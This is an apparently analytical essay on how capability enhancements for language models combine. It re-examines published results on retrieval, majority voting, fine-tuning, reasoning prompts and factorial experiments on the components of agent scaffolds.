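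A newer experiment covers larger models and measures exam accuracy instead of text prediction. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They then retrieved text from the pretraining datasets, so retrieval could help only if the models had not already absorbed everything useful in that text.

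They estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which they call a compute multiplier, from a curve fitted to the plain models' MMLU scores. They divided the compute that the curve gives for each score with retrieval by the compute that they had actually used. The last column instead divides by the compute that the curve gives for the plain model's score:

| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Points gained | Share of mistakes removed | Compute multiplier | Multiplier, both scores read off the curve |
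|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Fang and colleagues report an average multiplier of 4.9 and conclude that retrieval becomes more effective at first, then less effective as models grow. The initial increase may not be real, because the smallest plain model scored below the fitted curve and the next one scored above it, and they count these deviations as part of retrieval's effect. If both scores are taken from the curve instead, the multiplier falls from the start and then levels off at about 4.

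Retrieval removed about 23% of mistakes at every model size. Larger models gained fewer points because they had fewer mistakes to correct. These results don't suggest that they made worse use of the retrieved text. If 6% of MMLU questions are impossible to get right, as assumed in the fitted curve, the share of avoidable mistakes that retrieval removed rose slightly with model size, from 26% to 31%.

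The gains on MMLU barely changed when Fang and colleagues removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, so leaked questions don't explain them. Extra text doesn't explain them either, since a store about as large as the data each model had seen worked almost as well as the full one. The average multiplier was 6.2 for science and mathematics but only 2.5 for the humanities, so retrieved passages may help a model work through problems as well as recall facts.

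The gains could be very large on obscure facts. Fang and colleagues gave the same kind of retrieval to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 1.5% to 74.0%. The same model gained 6 points on MMLU, and majority voting then raised its score further.

### Trading pretraining text for a store

A developer with a fixed amount of text can train on all of it or keep some back for retrieval. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this choice with models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They varied the size of the store and whether its text was new to the model. Across nine benchmarks they fitted the loss on the correct answer as

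$$L = P(N,D) - C\,N^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D}{10N}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta R)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of pretraining tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the store, all in billions. $P$ is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is retrieval's gain. A positive $\delta$ means that the gain shrinks with model size, and a positive $\zeta$ means that it shrinks with more pretraining per parameter.

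Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, $\delta$ was 0.60, so a model ten times larger, with the same number of tokens per parameter, gains only a quarter as much from retrieval. The exceptions were two tests of commonsense and multi-step reasoning. On one of them, CommonsenseQA, a model ten times larger gains 2.7 times as much.

The trend reversed when Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where larger models with more pretraining generally gained more. A made-up example shows how both results can hold. If a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 0.4%, and a retrieved passage triples both, the loss on the right answer falls sharply, but the model still picks the wrong one. If a passage raises a larger model's probability for the right answer from 20% to 30%, while a wrong answer stays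 at 25%, the loss falls less, but the model switches to the right answer.

A continuous measure that compares the options gave a similar pattern, so this reversal isn't just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. It is also consistent with the shrinking point gains that Fang and colleagues found on MMLU. Their smallest model was twice the size of the largest one here, and gains can grow as models get better at using passages, then shrink once the models can answer most questions without them.

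For models from 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving text they had already seen in pretraining gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text, so the store didn't need to contain new information. A store with only one token per model parameter gave a median gain that was 91% of the largest observed.

Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores on factual tests kept rising as the retrieval store grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. The results may differ partly because a small store already contains more of the answers for some tests than for others. Wikipedia alone gave their 7-billion-parameter model all of the full store's gain on Natural Questions, but only about two thirds of it on TriviaQA.

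Singh and colleagues also calculated how many extra pretraining tokens each token in the retrieval store could replace. It could replace more than one once a model had seen about five tokens per parameter, and the number kept growing with more pretraining. As with compute-equivalent gains, this growth reflects the falling returns to pretraining and doesn't mean retrieval helped more.

Building a store also takes little compute. The embedding model that Shao and colleagues used has 177 million parameters and reads each passage once. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take roughly 120 times the compute. Using the store adds compute, however, because every question requires a search and a longer prompt.

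None of these size comparisons includes a frontier model. The largest model that Fang and colleagues trained used $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and GPT-4 is commonly estimated to have used nearly 30 times as much. It is therefore unknown whether retrieving public facts still removes a quarter of the mistakes that today's strongest models make.

### Private and recent information

The substitution argument applies only to facts in the pretraining data. A larger model trained on the same text still can't answer questions about last week's prices or a company's files from memory. In the example above, $a$ would be zero for such questions at every size, so retrieval would add 60 points to each model's score. If larger models are also better at using retrieved text, the gain would grow with model size.

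This distinction can be hard to see when comparing successive commercial models. A new model may know last year's news because its training data ends later, not because it is larger.

Borgeaud and colleagues tested retrieval on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited months after they collected their data. Retrieval improved predictions at all four model sizes, even though the store was as old as the training data. Older pages often contained related facts, such as the new dates of the postponed Tokyo Paralympics. Updating a store also costs far less than retraining a model, and developers can give each customer a separate store. But none of the five studies tested private documents, so the claim that larger models use such documents better is based on results with public text.

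Even a capable model's accuracy with retrieval depends on what is in the collection it searches. When Fang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 retrieve from a standard 2023 copy of Wikipedia, it scored 55.4% on SimpleQA. A standard copy from 2025 raised the score to 59.1%, and their own copy from the same month, which kept more of the tables and fact boxes, raised it to 69.0%. Adding the pages outside Wikipedia that SimpleQA lists as sources raised it to 85.2%.

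## Combining fine-tuning, sampling and retrieval

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and two techniques each fix 20 of the 50 failures when used alone. If they fix entirely different failures, using both fixes 40 and the model scores 90. If 15 of the failures they fix are the same, using both fixes only 25 and the model scores 75. In that case, the second technique adds 5 points to a model that already has the first, compared with 20 points to the plain model.

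If two techniques fixed mistakes independently, about 8 mistakes would be fixed by both by chance, and the combined score would be 82, which matches the prediction from multiplying error ratios. An overlap of 15 suggests that both techniques fix the same kind of mistake, and no overlap suggests that they fix different kinds.

This count assumes that each technique corrects the same answers whether or not the other is present, which isn't always true. One technique may make wrong some answers that the other corrects, which lowers the score below the predicted one. The pair can also score above 90 if some questions need both techniques, for example because they require a formula from a textbook and careful arithmetic.

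### Retrieval with majority vote

On a two-choice question, majority voting hurts if the model usually picks the wrong answer. A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) covers questions with more possible answers. Let $p_1$ be the probability that one sample gives the right answer and $p_k$ the probability that it gives a particular wrong one. If the wrong answer is more likely, a vote over $N$ samples picks the right answer with a probability of at most

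$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

With $p_1$ at 10%, $p_k$ at 40% and 40 samples, this is 1.8%. A single sample is right 10% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

If a retrieved passage raises the probability of the right answer to 40% and leaves six wrong answers at 10% each, a second bound in the theorem guarantees that the vote is right at least 89% of the time. On this question, retrieval alone raises accuracy by 30 points and voting alone lowers it by at least 8, but together they raise it by at least 79.

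Fang and colleagues tested both techniques on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, separately and together. The model reasoned step by step in every condition. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA is a test of graduate-level science, and all scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Neither | Vote | Retrieval | Both | Sum of separate gains | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
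| MMLU | 71.6 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| MATH-500 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 64.3 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| SimpleQA | 1.5 | – | 74.0 | – | – | – |

On the first three benchmarks, the combined gain is within half a point of the sum of the separate gains. For SimpleQA, Fang and colleagues give no voting scores but report that voting didn't help. We would expect this from the theorem, because voting relies on the model tending towards the right answer, and a model that has never learned a fact has no such tendency.

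These gains are too small to show which rule for combining them is correct. On MMLU, adding points predicts 81.4%, adding log-odds predicts 80.8% and multiplying error ratios predicts 80.6%, all close to the measured 81.0%. The result does rule out heavy overlap between the two enhancements, which would have left their combined score little above 77.7%.

Voting gives the same gain as multiplying training compute by 2.10, retrieval by 3.56, and the two together by 8.14, slightly more than the product of the separate factors, 7.5. The combined factor also exceeds the product in three of MMLU's four subject groups, but is below it in the humanities. However, Fang and colleagues read these factors off a curve for their own models, which were trained on far less text per parameter than Llama 3.1.

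The gains could also add up even if the two techniques corrected answers to some of the same questions. For example, 3 points from questions that either technique could correct alone might be offset by 3 points from questions that needed both. On the biology part of GPQA, voting alone added 0.1 points, retrieval alone 0.5, and both together 2.3. This weakly suggests that some questions needed both, but there are so few questions that it may well be chance.

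Fang and colleagues raised the combined techniques' MMLU score from 81.0% to 82.1% by choosing more varied documents and giving each sample a random subset of them. One likely reason for the gain is that a misleading passage then affects only some of the votes.

### Cleaned data with majority vote

Voting also remained useful after fine-tuning in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced a family of models called Minerva. The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, using a cleaning procedure that kept the mathematical notation. They then took a majority vote over many solutions to each problem. Each cell below gives the scores of PaLM, Minerva, and Minerva with voting, in that order:

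| Parameters | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5, 14.1, 25.4 | 1.5, 7.7, 12.5 | 4.1, 16.2, 28.4 | 22.0, 35.6, 43.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4, 27.6, 43.4 | 5.9, 12.9, 23.5 | 33.0, 52.4, 68.5 | 39.1, 53.9, 63.5 |
| 540 billion | 8.8, 33.6, 50.3 | 7.1, 17.6, 30.8 | 56.5, 58.8, 78.5 | 58.7, 63.9, 75.0 |

OCWCourses is a set of problems from university science courses. On all four benchmarks, voting adds more points as Minerva grows. In log-odds, the effect of voting on MATH is about 0.7 at every size, while on the other three benchmarks it is largest at 540 billion parameters. The largest model achieved these gains with fewer samples than the smaller models on at least two benchmarks, including MATH, where it used 64 instead of 256.

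Fine-tuning may have made voting more useful by making the right answer the most likely one on more problems. Testing this on MATH or OCWCourses would also require PaLM's scores with voting but no fine-tuning. Without them, the results, like AlphaCode's, only show the effect of adding each enhancement on top of the previous ones.

The compute-equivalent gains don't show how much voting added to fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from Minerva's fine-tuning at a factor of more than 67 on the two harder mathematics benchmarks, MATH and OCWCourses, and the gain from fine-tuning and voting together at more than 2,000. Because both figures are lower bounds, voting's true contribution could be larger or smaller than their ratio of about 30.

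The figures also come from different methods. The 67-fold gain comes from comparing two models directly. Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which took about 67 times as much compute to train. No larger PaLM was available, so 67 is a lower bound, and the true gain could be 70 or 7,000. Voting widens Minerva's lead, but the estimate stays at 67 because the comparison is still with the same PaLM model.

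The 2,000 appears to come from a straight line that Davidson and colleagues fitted to PaLM's scores and extended far beyond the largest model. On that line, fine-tuning alone is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1,700 on MATH and 67 on OCWCourses, and fine-tuning with voting is equivalent to multiplying it by 1.2 million and 2,400. Dividing the combined estimates by those for fine-tuning alone instead gives voting a factor of about 700 on MATH and 36 on OCWCourses. The 700 is so large because PaLM gained only about 4 points on MATH for every tenfold increase in compute, so the 11 points from voting equal almost three tenfold increases. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly high.

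Their figure of over 3,900 for InstructGPT has a different weakness. They multiplied a gain of 30 from fine-tuning on demonstrations by a gain of 130 from the preference tuning that followed. They measured the 130 on models that already had the fine-tuning, so it accounts for any overlap between the two. But the multiplication is valid only if fine-tuning on demonstrations still gives a gain of 30 at 175 billion parameters, and there was no GPT-3 model 30 times larger to check this against. The figure therefore can't be evidence that gains multiply.

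AlphaCode gives a cleaner lower bound on what sampling adds to other enhancements. With fine-tuning improvements and a method for choosing among programs already in place, a 300-million-parameter model that wrote a million programs per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. Here too, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra samples would have helped without the other enhancements.

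### Reinforcement learning with best-of-many sampling

*WebGPT* (2021) describes an early test of whether the gains from reinforcement learning overlap with those from sampling. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. They used this reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-many sampling. For the sampling, they generated up to 64 answers without training the model further and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

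People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone improved the ratings slightly, but adding it to best-of-many sampling hardly improved them further.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-many sampling both select for answers that the same reward model scores highly, so they would tend to make the same improvements. WebGPT offers several possible reasons why sampling did better. Having many attempts may help in itself. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-many sampling, so sampling may have been less able than reinforcement learning to exploit its errors. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, and might have done better with a different setup. WebGPT is therefore good evidence that gains overlap when two methods share a reward model,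 but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

Yue and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score with one attempt but lowered it when one correct answer in 256 attempts was enough. Because the effect changes sign, no order-preserving rescaling of the scores can remove this interaction. However, the 256-attempt score assumes perfect selection among the answers, which is possible only when something outside the model can recognise a correct one.

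### Prompts for models that already reason

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared seven prompting techniques with a direct request for the answer on ten multiple-choice tests. They ran every technique on eight model configurations with no built-in reasoning requested and on four that reason before answering. Five of the techniques ask the model to reason, for instance by planning first or by working through similar questions of its own. The changes are in percentage points:

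| Prompting technique | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Write similar questions first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan, then solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Step by step, as an expert | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Step by step, inductively | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Repeat the question | −1.15 | −0.39 |

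ReasonLab compares the techniques without combining them, so it can't show how much two of these prompts would gain together. The five successful prompts gained almost the same amount, but that doesn't prove they corrected the same questions. All five together could add about 22 points if they corrected entirely different questions and didn't undo one another's corrections, but they would add less than 5 points if they corrected the same ones. The second possibility seems much more likely, because all five work by getting the model to write out its reasoning, and the two prompts that don't ask for reasoning gained nothing.

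The right-hand column does test a combination, because each prompt is added to the model's own reasoning. No prompt helped there, and the only statistically significant change was the loss of 2.95 points. A ceiling on scores can't explain this, because the reasoning models averaged 70.8% with direct prompting, and the same shift in log-odds that the best prompt gave the other group would have added 3.7 points.

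The two groups consist of different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the difference between them. Preet and colleagues avoided this problem by switching reasoning on within a single model. This added 12.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but they didn't test the other prompts on these two models. Their scores also depend on how a program extracts the answers. When models wrote similar questions first, extracting the first answer in the output instead of the last changed the measured accuracy by more than 30 points. The experiment used only multiple-choice tests with one response per question, so it didn't test majority voting.

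### Splitting the gain from reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can also complement extra computation if it teaches a model to use that computation well. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two effects. Reasoning models score higher when they write longer chains of reasoning, so one can draw a line through a reasoning model's scores at different lengths. The split then has two steps:

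1. At the length of reasoning that the model used before reinforcement learning, measure how far its old score lies below the line. This is the direct benefit of the training.
2. Follow the line to the longer reasoning that the trained model actually uses. This is the benefit of the extra length.

In an example from a later paper by Ord, the trained model's reasoning was about 30 times longer, and most of the improvement came from this extra length. Ord estimated this by fitting a curve, but the direct benefit of training was substantially smaller whichever S-shaped curve he used.

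How much credit each part gets depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a model scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40 | 42 |
| After reinforcement learning | 47 | 70 |

Ord counts the training first, which credits it with 7 points and longer reasoning with 23. If longer reasoning is counted first, it gets 2 points and the training gets 28. Separately, the two add only 9 points, and the other 21 require both. Ord recognises this dependence when he describes the training as unlocking the productive use of longer reasoning. His split is therefore compatible with the training being indispensable, and it supports the narrower claim that most of the improvement is available only to users who pay for the longer output.

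One objection to Ord's earlier statements was that reinforcement learning makes models much better even at the same length. His split does find such an improvement, but a smaller one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* raises two further objections and discusses his broader claim that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match what 100 times more reasoning provides. First, the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, which makes any such exchange rate uncertain. Second, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, so the expense of long reasoning may not last. The second objection affects the economic consequences but not the split itself.

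Ord also says his analysis needs to be extended to models from other companies and to successive generations of reasoning models, where more reinforcement learning might raise the whole line, change its slope or extend it to longer reasoning. Outsiders can't easily test the effect of more reinforcement learning, because new releases usually include other improvements.

### The SaferAI forecast

In a forecast for the non-profit SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Lifland and colleagues had to reduce evidence of this kind to a single number, $M$, which represents how well the kinds of enhancement combine. At their preferred value of 0.6, the second-largest gain counts as $161^{0.6}$, or about 21, and the smallest as $16^{0.6^4}$, or about 1.4.

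An enhancement's discount therefore depends only on its rank. The formula would reduce the smallest gain from 16 to 1.4 even if it came from a tool that fixed mistakes nothing else could fix. With $M$ between 0 and 1, the formula also cannot represent two enhancements that do worse together than the better one does alone, or two whose combined gain exceeds the product of their separate gains.

The experiments above give very different values of $M$. For retrieval and voting on MMLU, solving $3.56 \times 2.10^M = 8.14$ gives an $M$ of about 1.1, slightly above the value of 1 that means full multiplication. For WebGPT's reinforcement learning and best-of-many sampling, $M$ must be close to zero. $M$ is also near zero for built-in reasoning combined with a prompt that asks for reasoning, if the prompt would have helped the same model without built-in reasoning.

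$M$ also seems to vary within a given pair of kinds. Davidson and colleagues class Minerva's cleaned papers and preference tuning as data enhancements, and voting and best-of-many sampling as solution choice. Voting added a great deal to Minerva's fine-tuning, but in WebGPT, combining reinforcement learning with best-of-many sampling was barely better than best-of-many sampling alone. An average of 0.6 could still be about right for a large collection of enhancements, but none of these experiments was designed to estimate it.

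## Factorial experiments on the parts of an agent

A scaffold usually has several parts, such as tools, a planning step and a memory. Developers often judge each part by ablation, which means removing it from the complete agent and recording how far the score falls. Here are two made-up agents with two parts, A and B:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Loss without A | Loss without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
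| Either part is enough | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent needs both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 20 |

In the first case, the ablation makes both parts look useless, although removing both would lower the agent's score by 20 points. In the second, it attributes 40 points to them in total, twice what they add together. Testing the agent with neither part would reveal both mistakes, because that is the only one of the four combinations the ablation leaves out. Five parts, however, have 32 combinations, and removing one part at a time tests only six of them, so each part is measured only when the other four are present.

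A factorial experiment tests all 32. With the other parts held fixed, the interaction between A and B is

$$I_{AB} = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0$$

where $Y_{AB}$ is the score with both parts and $Y_0$ the score with neither. It is −20 in the first case and +20 in the second. With five parts, researchers can calculate it for all eight settings of the other three and see whether a third part changes it. Each part's average effect compares the 16 versions that have it with the 16 that lack it, so every run contributes to every estimate.

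Testing a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations takes fewer runs. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, ran eight of the 16 combinations of four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. Their choice of eight separates the average effect of each addition from the pairwise interactions, but not the pairwise interactions from one another. On the easier tasks, the agent scored 0.910 with no additions and 0.885 with all four. One of the additions, a search tool, seems to have caused the drop, since the agent scored 0.911 with the other three.

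### Five parts in 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran the full design. Each of the five parts is a short block of instructions in the prompt:

- Tool use defines commands, such as searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Planning asks the model to work out what information it still needs before it acts.
- Memory asks it to keep track of the facts it has gathered.
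- Structured reasoning asks for evidence, gaps and a next step in a fixed format.
- Reflection asks it, after each observation, whether that observation was useful.

The main model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, tested on 100 school word problems from GSM8K and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The HotpotQA score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference.

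In the first run on HotpotQA, tool use alone beat all 15 larger combinations that included it. Liu then repeated the main combinations ten times. Tool use alone averaged 0.233 and the complete agent 0.177, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023). All ten larger combinations with reported averages scored lower than tool use alone, six of them significantly and four by margins small enough to be chance.

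Some of these effects are roughly additive. Memory lowered the tool-using agent's score by 0.006, reflection lowered it by 0.040, and the two together lowered it by 0.040. Planning did more harm when the agent had more components. It lowered the score by 0.011 when added to tools alone, by 0.034 when added to tools and reasoning, and by 0.050 when added to tools, reasoning and reflection.

On GSM8K, the best agent had three parts. Tool use alone solved 22% of the problems, adding reflection raised that to 33%, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%. Adding memory made almost no difference (42%), but adding planning as well lowered the score to 24%. A developer who started with tool use and added one part at a time could therefore reach the best combination, with the score rising at each step. This contradicts Liu's claim that such a developer would stop at tool use because every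 single addition makes things worse.

### Reasoning and reflection beside tools

The most interesting interaction is between structured reasoning and reflection in an agent that already has tools. These are the HotpotQA scores:

| Parts | 8 billion, first run | 8 billion, ten runs | 70 billion, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
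| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| Interaction | +0.126 | +0.045 | −0.022 |

In the first run, with tools available, reasoning and reflection each lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.07 when added alone. If these losses had added, the model would have scored 0.145 with both, but it scored 0.271, an interaction of +0.126. Without tools, the interaction was −0.048. The effect of combining reasoning and reflection therefore depended on tools, which ablating one part at a time could not have shown.

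Averaged over ten runs, the interaction shrank to 0.045. The ten include the first run, and the other nine average only about 0.036. Some shrinkage was expected, because Liu chose this combination for its large interaction in the first run. If the scores vary independently, 0.045 is about two standard errors above zero. Even if the true interaction is that large, it would mean that the two parts undo most of each other's harm, not that they improve on tools alone.

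At 70 billion parameters, reflection added 0.072, reasoning added 0.022, and both together added 0.072. The two gains appear to overlap, though this result comes from a single run.

### The complete agent at five levels of capability

Liu tested fewer combinations on three more models. On HotpotQA, the complete agent never clearly beat the best smaller one:

| Model | Tools alone | Best smaller combination | All five parts |
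|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (ten runs) | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | 0.396 to 0.398 | 0.398 |

Liu reports that the best smaller agent's relative lead over the complete agent fell from 32% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 19% on the 70-billion-parameter one, and to roughly zero on Claude Haiku 4.5. The absolute lead didn't narrow between the two Llama models (0.056 on the smaller, 0.069 on the larger). The 70-billion-parameter figure is also inflated because it is the best of 31 smaller combinations in one run, and the difference from the complete agent isn't significant (p = 0.13).

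Comparing the complete agent with tools alone gives a clearer trend and avoids choosing the best configuration after seeing the results. The four extra parts lowered performance by 0.065 and 0.015 on the two Qwen models and by 0.056 on the smaller Llama, but made almost no difference on the two strongest models. Extra instructions thus seem to become harmless as models improve. However, only the 8-billion-parameter result comes from repeated runs, and the 70-billion-parameter model ran at reduced numerical precision.

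### Additive effects that change sign

Liu calls the interference "primarily additive" because a statistical model with one fixed effect per part explains 92% of the variation among the 32 first-run scores. Adding all ten pairwise interactions raised this to 94% but made the model worse at predicting left-out scores. Yet Liu also reports that parts often switch from harmful to helpful depending on which other parts are present. Reasoning, for example, lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tools alone but raised it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection.

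Both can be true because tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in the reported scores. The average effects of the other four parts account for another 5%, and interactions and noise for about 8%. The additive model therefore predicts the effect of adding tools very well, but it is a much less reliable guide to which other parts to add. For example, it predicts that reflection slightly improves the tool-using agent, but reflection lowered that agent's score in the first run and did so significantly over ten runs.

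The evidence for each individual sign change is also weak. Liu compared 325 cases of adding a part to a smaller and to a larger combination, and the part helped more in the larger one in 56% of them. Purely additive effects with random noise would give about 50%, which is within the interval of 43% to 66%. None of the 20 largest discrepancies was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

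Even the dominance of tool use is partly an artefact. The tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without these instructions had no defined way to finish and scored 0.04 on average.

All the scores are low. The best agent solved 43% of GSM8K's school problems, while Fang and colleagues got 48.7% from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on much harder competition problems with only step-by-step reasoning. Liu limited each agent to four steps of at most 256 tokens, so a part that makes the model write more may leave too few tokens for the answer, which could explain some of the interference. A control that replaced the real parts with meaningless text scored about 0.03, but agents without tools scored about the same anyway. Adding the meaningless text to the tool-using agent would have been a better test, though neither version would address the output limit.

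### Compiler feedback and search in Lean

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of overlap. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it. GPT-5.2 had to translate the statements of 400 textbook theorems into Lean, without proving them. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and two AI judges both found it faithful to the original.

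The agent could have any of three tools. One was a smaller model fine-tuned for such translations, one ran the Lean compiler and returned its error messages, and one searched for the names and definitions in Lean's library. The table shows the percentage of faithful translations:

| Other tools | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Translator | 24.50 | 58.75 |
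| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Translator and search | 36.00 | 60.50 |

Averaged over the versions with and without the translator, search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback and 1.2 with it. The difference, −11.1 points, is the interaction between search and feedback. The interaction between feedback and the translator was −5.9 points, and the interaction between search and the translator was close to zero.

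The overlap between search and feedback also appears in log-odds, where search added about 0.7 without feedback and 0.03 with it, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the overlap. The design has a small flaw, in that the version with no tools answered in one go while the others could take up to 24 steps. But the overlap is nearly as large (−9.75 points) among the four versions with the translator, all of which worked in steps.

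The likely reason is that both tools draw on the same Lean installation, so the agent can learn that a name doesn't exist from either an error message or a search. The agent with feedback still called the compiler 30% less often when it could also search, a benefit that final scores alone would not show.

The translator might interfere with feedback, because it helped when the agent had no feedback but hurt when it did. But adding the translator to feedback alone lowered the score by only 2.5 points, or ten theorems out of 400, and the complete agent trailed the best pair by only six. Zhang and colleagues also ran the complete agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and got similar final scores. They didn't test the other combinations on those models, so the interactions are established only for GPT-5.2.

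### Retrieval pipelines

Retrieval systems have too many possible settings for a full factorial experiment to be practical. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, varied eight stages, from how documents are split to how the final answer is checked, which gives 30,720 combinations. They ran 167 of them, selected by an algorithm to make the effects as easy to estimate as possible. That was too few to estimate all 28 pairwise interactions at once, so they also compared the gains of combined pipelines with the sums of their components' separate gains.

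Three changes stood out for ranking relevant documents near the top. Reranking the results added 0.084 to a baseline score of 0.412, adding a short description of the document to each passage added 0.062, and switching off a filter that favours varied results added 0.046. Added together, these gains would have raised the score by 47%, but a pipeline with all three changes raised it by 17%.

Levy and colleagues attribute the shortfall to partial overlap, but their ablation doesn't fit that explanation well. Undoing the three changes one at a time in the combined pipeline lowered the score by 0.072, 0.055 and 0.029, so each kept most of its value. Those losses add up to more than twice the pipeline's total gain of about 0.07. If overlap among the three were the only effect, their sum could not exceed that gain. Other parts of the pipeline must therefore have lowered the score, or the parts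 must interact in a more complicated way. At least two other parts were slightly harmful, since removing them raised the score by 0.015 and 0.008.

The result was different for faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved text supports the answer. The predicted gain based on the separate effects of four choices was 28%, and the best complete pipeline gained 32%, though some of that may come from selecting the best of many runs. Levy and colleagues had said in advance that they would consider interactions important if they explained at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, but the interactions explained about 4%.

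One pair had looked much stronger than the rest, so the team ran a follow-up on all 20 combinations of five ways to rewrite a question and four ways to check the evidence. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but small, explaining about 3% of the variation left over by the other effects. Some combinations still differed noticeably from the additive prediction. For example, splitting a question into simpler ones scored 5 points below the prediction with no check, and almost 5 points above it with a check that drafts several answers and verifies them. These results come from only 43 different questions.

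Smaller tests show that such estimates can be unstable. The interaction between reranking and the balance of keyword and meaning-based search was −0.110 on one set of 76 questions and +0.027 on another of 96, but the interaction between reranking and the variety filter was −0.058 on both sets.

### Harmful parts in a complete programming agent

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, used much stronger models but tested far fewer combinations. Besides comparing whole scaffolds on ten models, they added parts to a minimal programming scaffold, first one at a time and then all together. The 200 tasks, from ProgramBench, require the agent to rebuild a whole program so that it behaves like the original. The changes are in points:

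| Version | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold (score) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Specialised subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Subagents are separate runs of the model that each handle one subtask and report back. The specialised ones studied the original program, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the result. Context compression shortens the record of earlier work when it gets too long.

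On Qwen3.7-Max, the complete agent gained 7.37 points, more than the 5.62 obtained by adding up the separate effects of its parts. The separate gains from tools and specialised subagents add up to 10.48 points, but context compression on its own lowered the score by 4.86. The complete agent's gain is smaller than 10.48 points, but this doesn't show that tools and subagents overlap, because the complete agent also includes compression.

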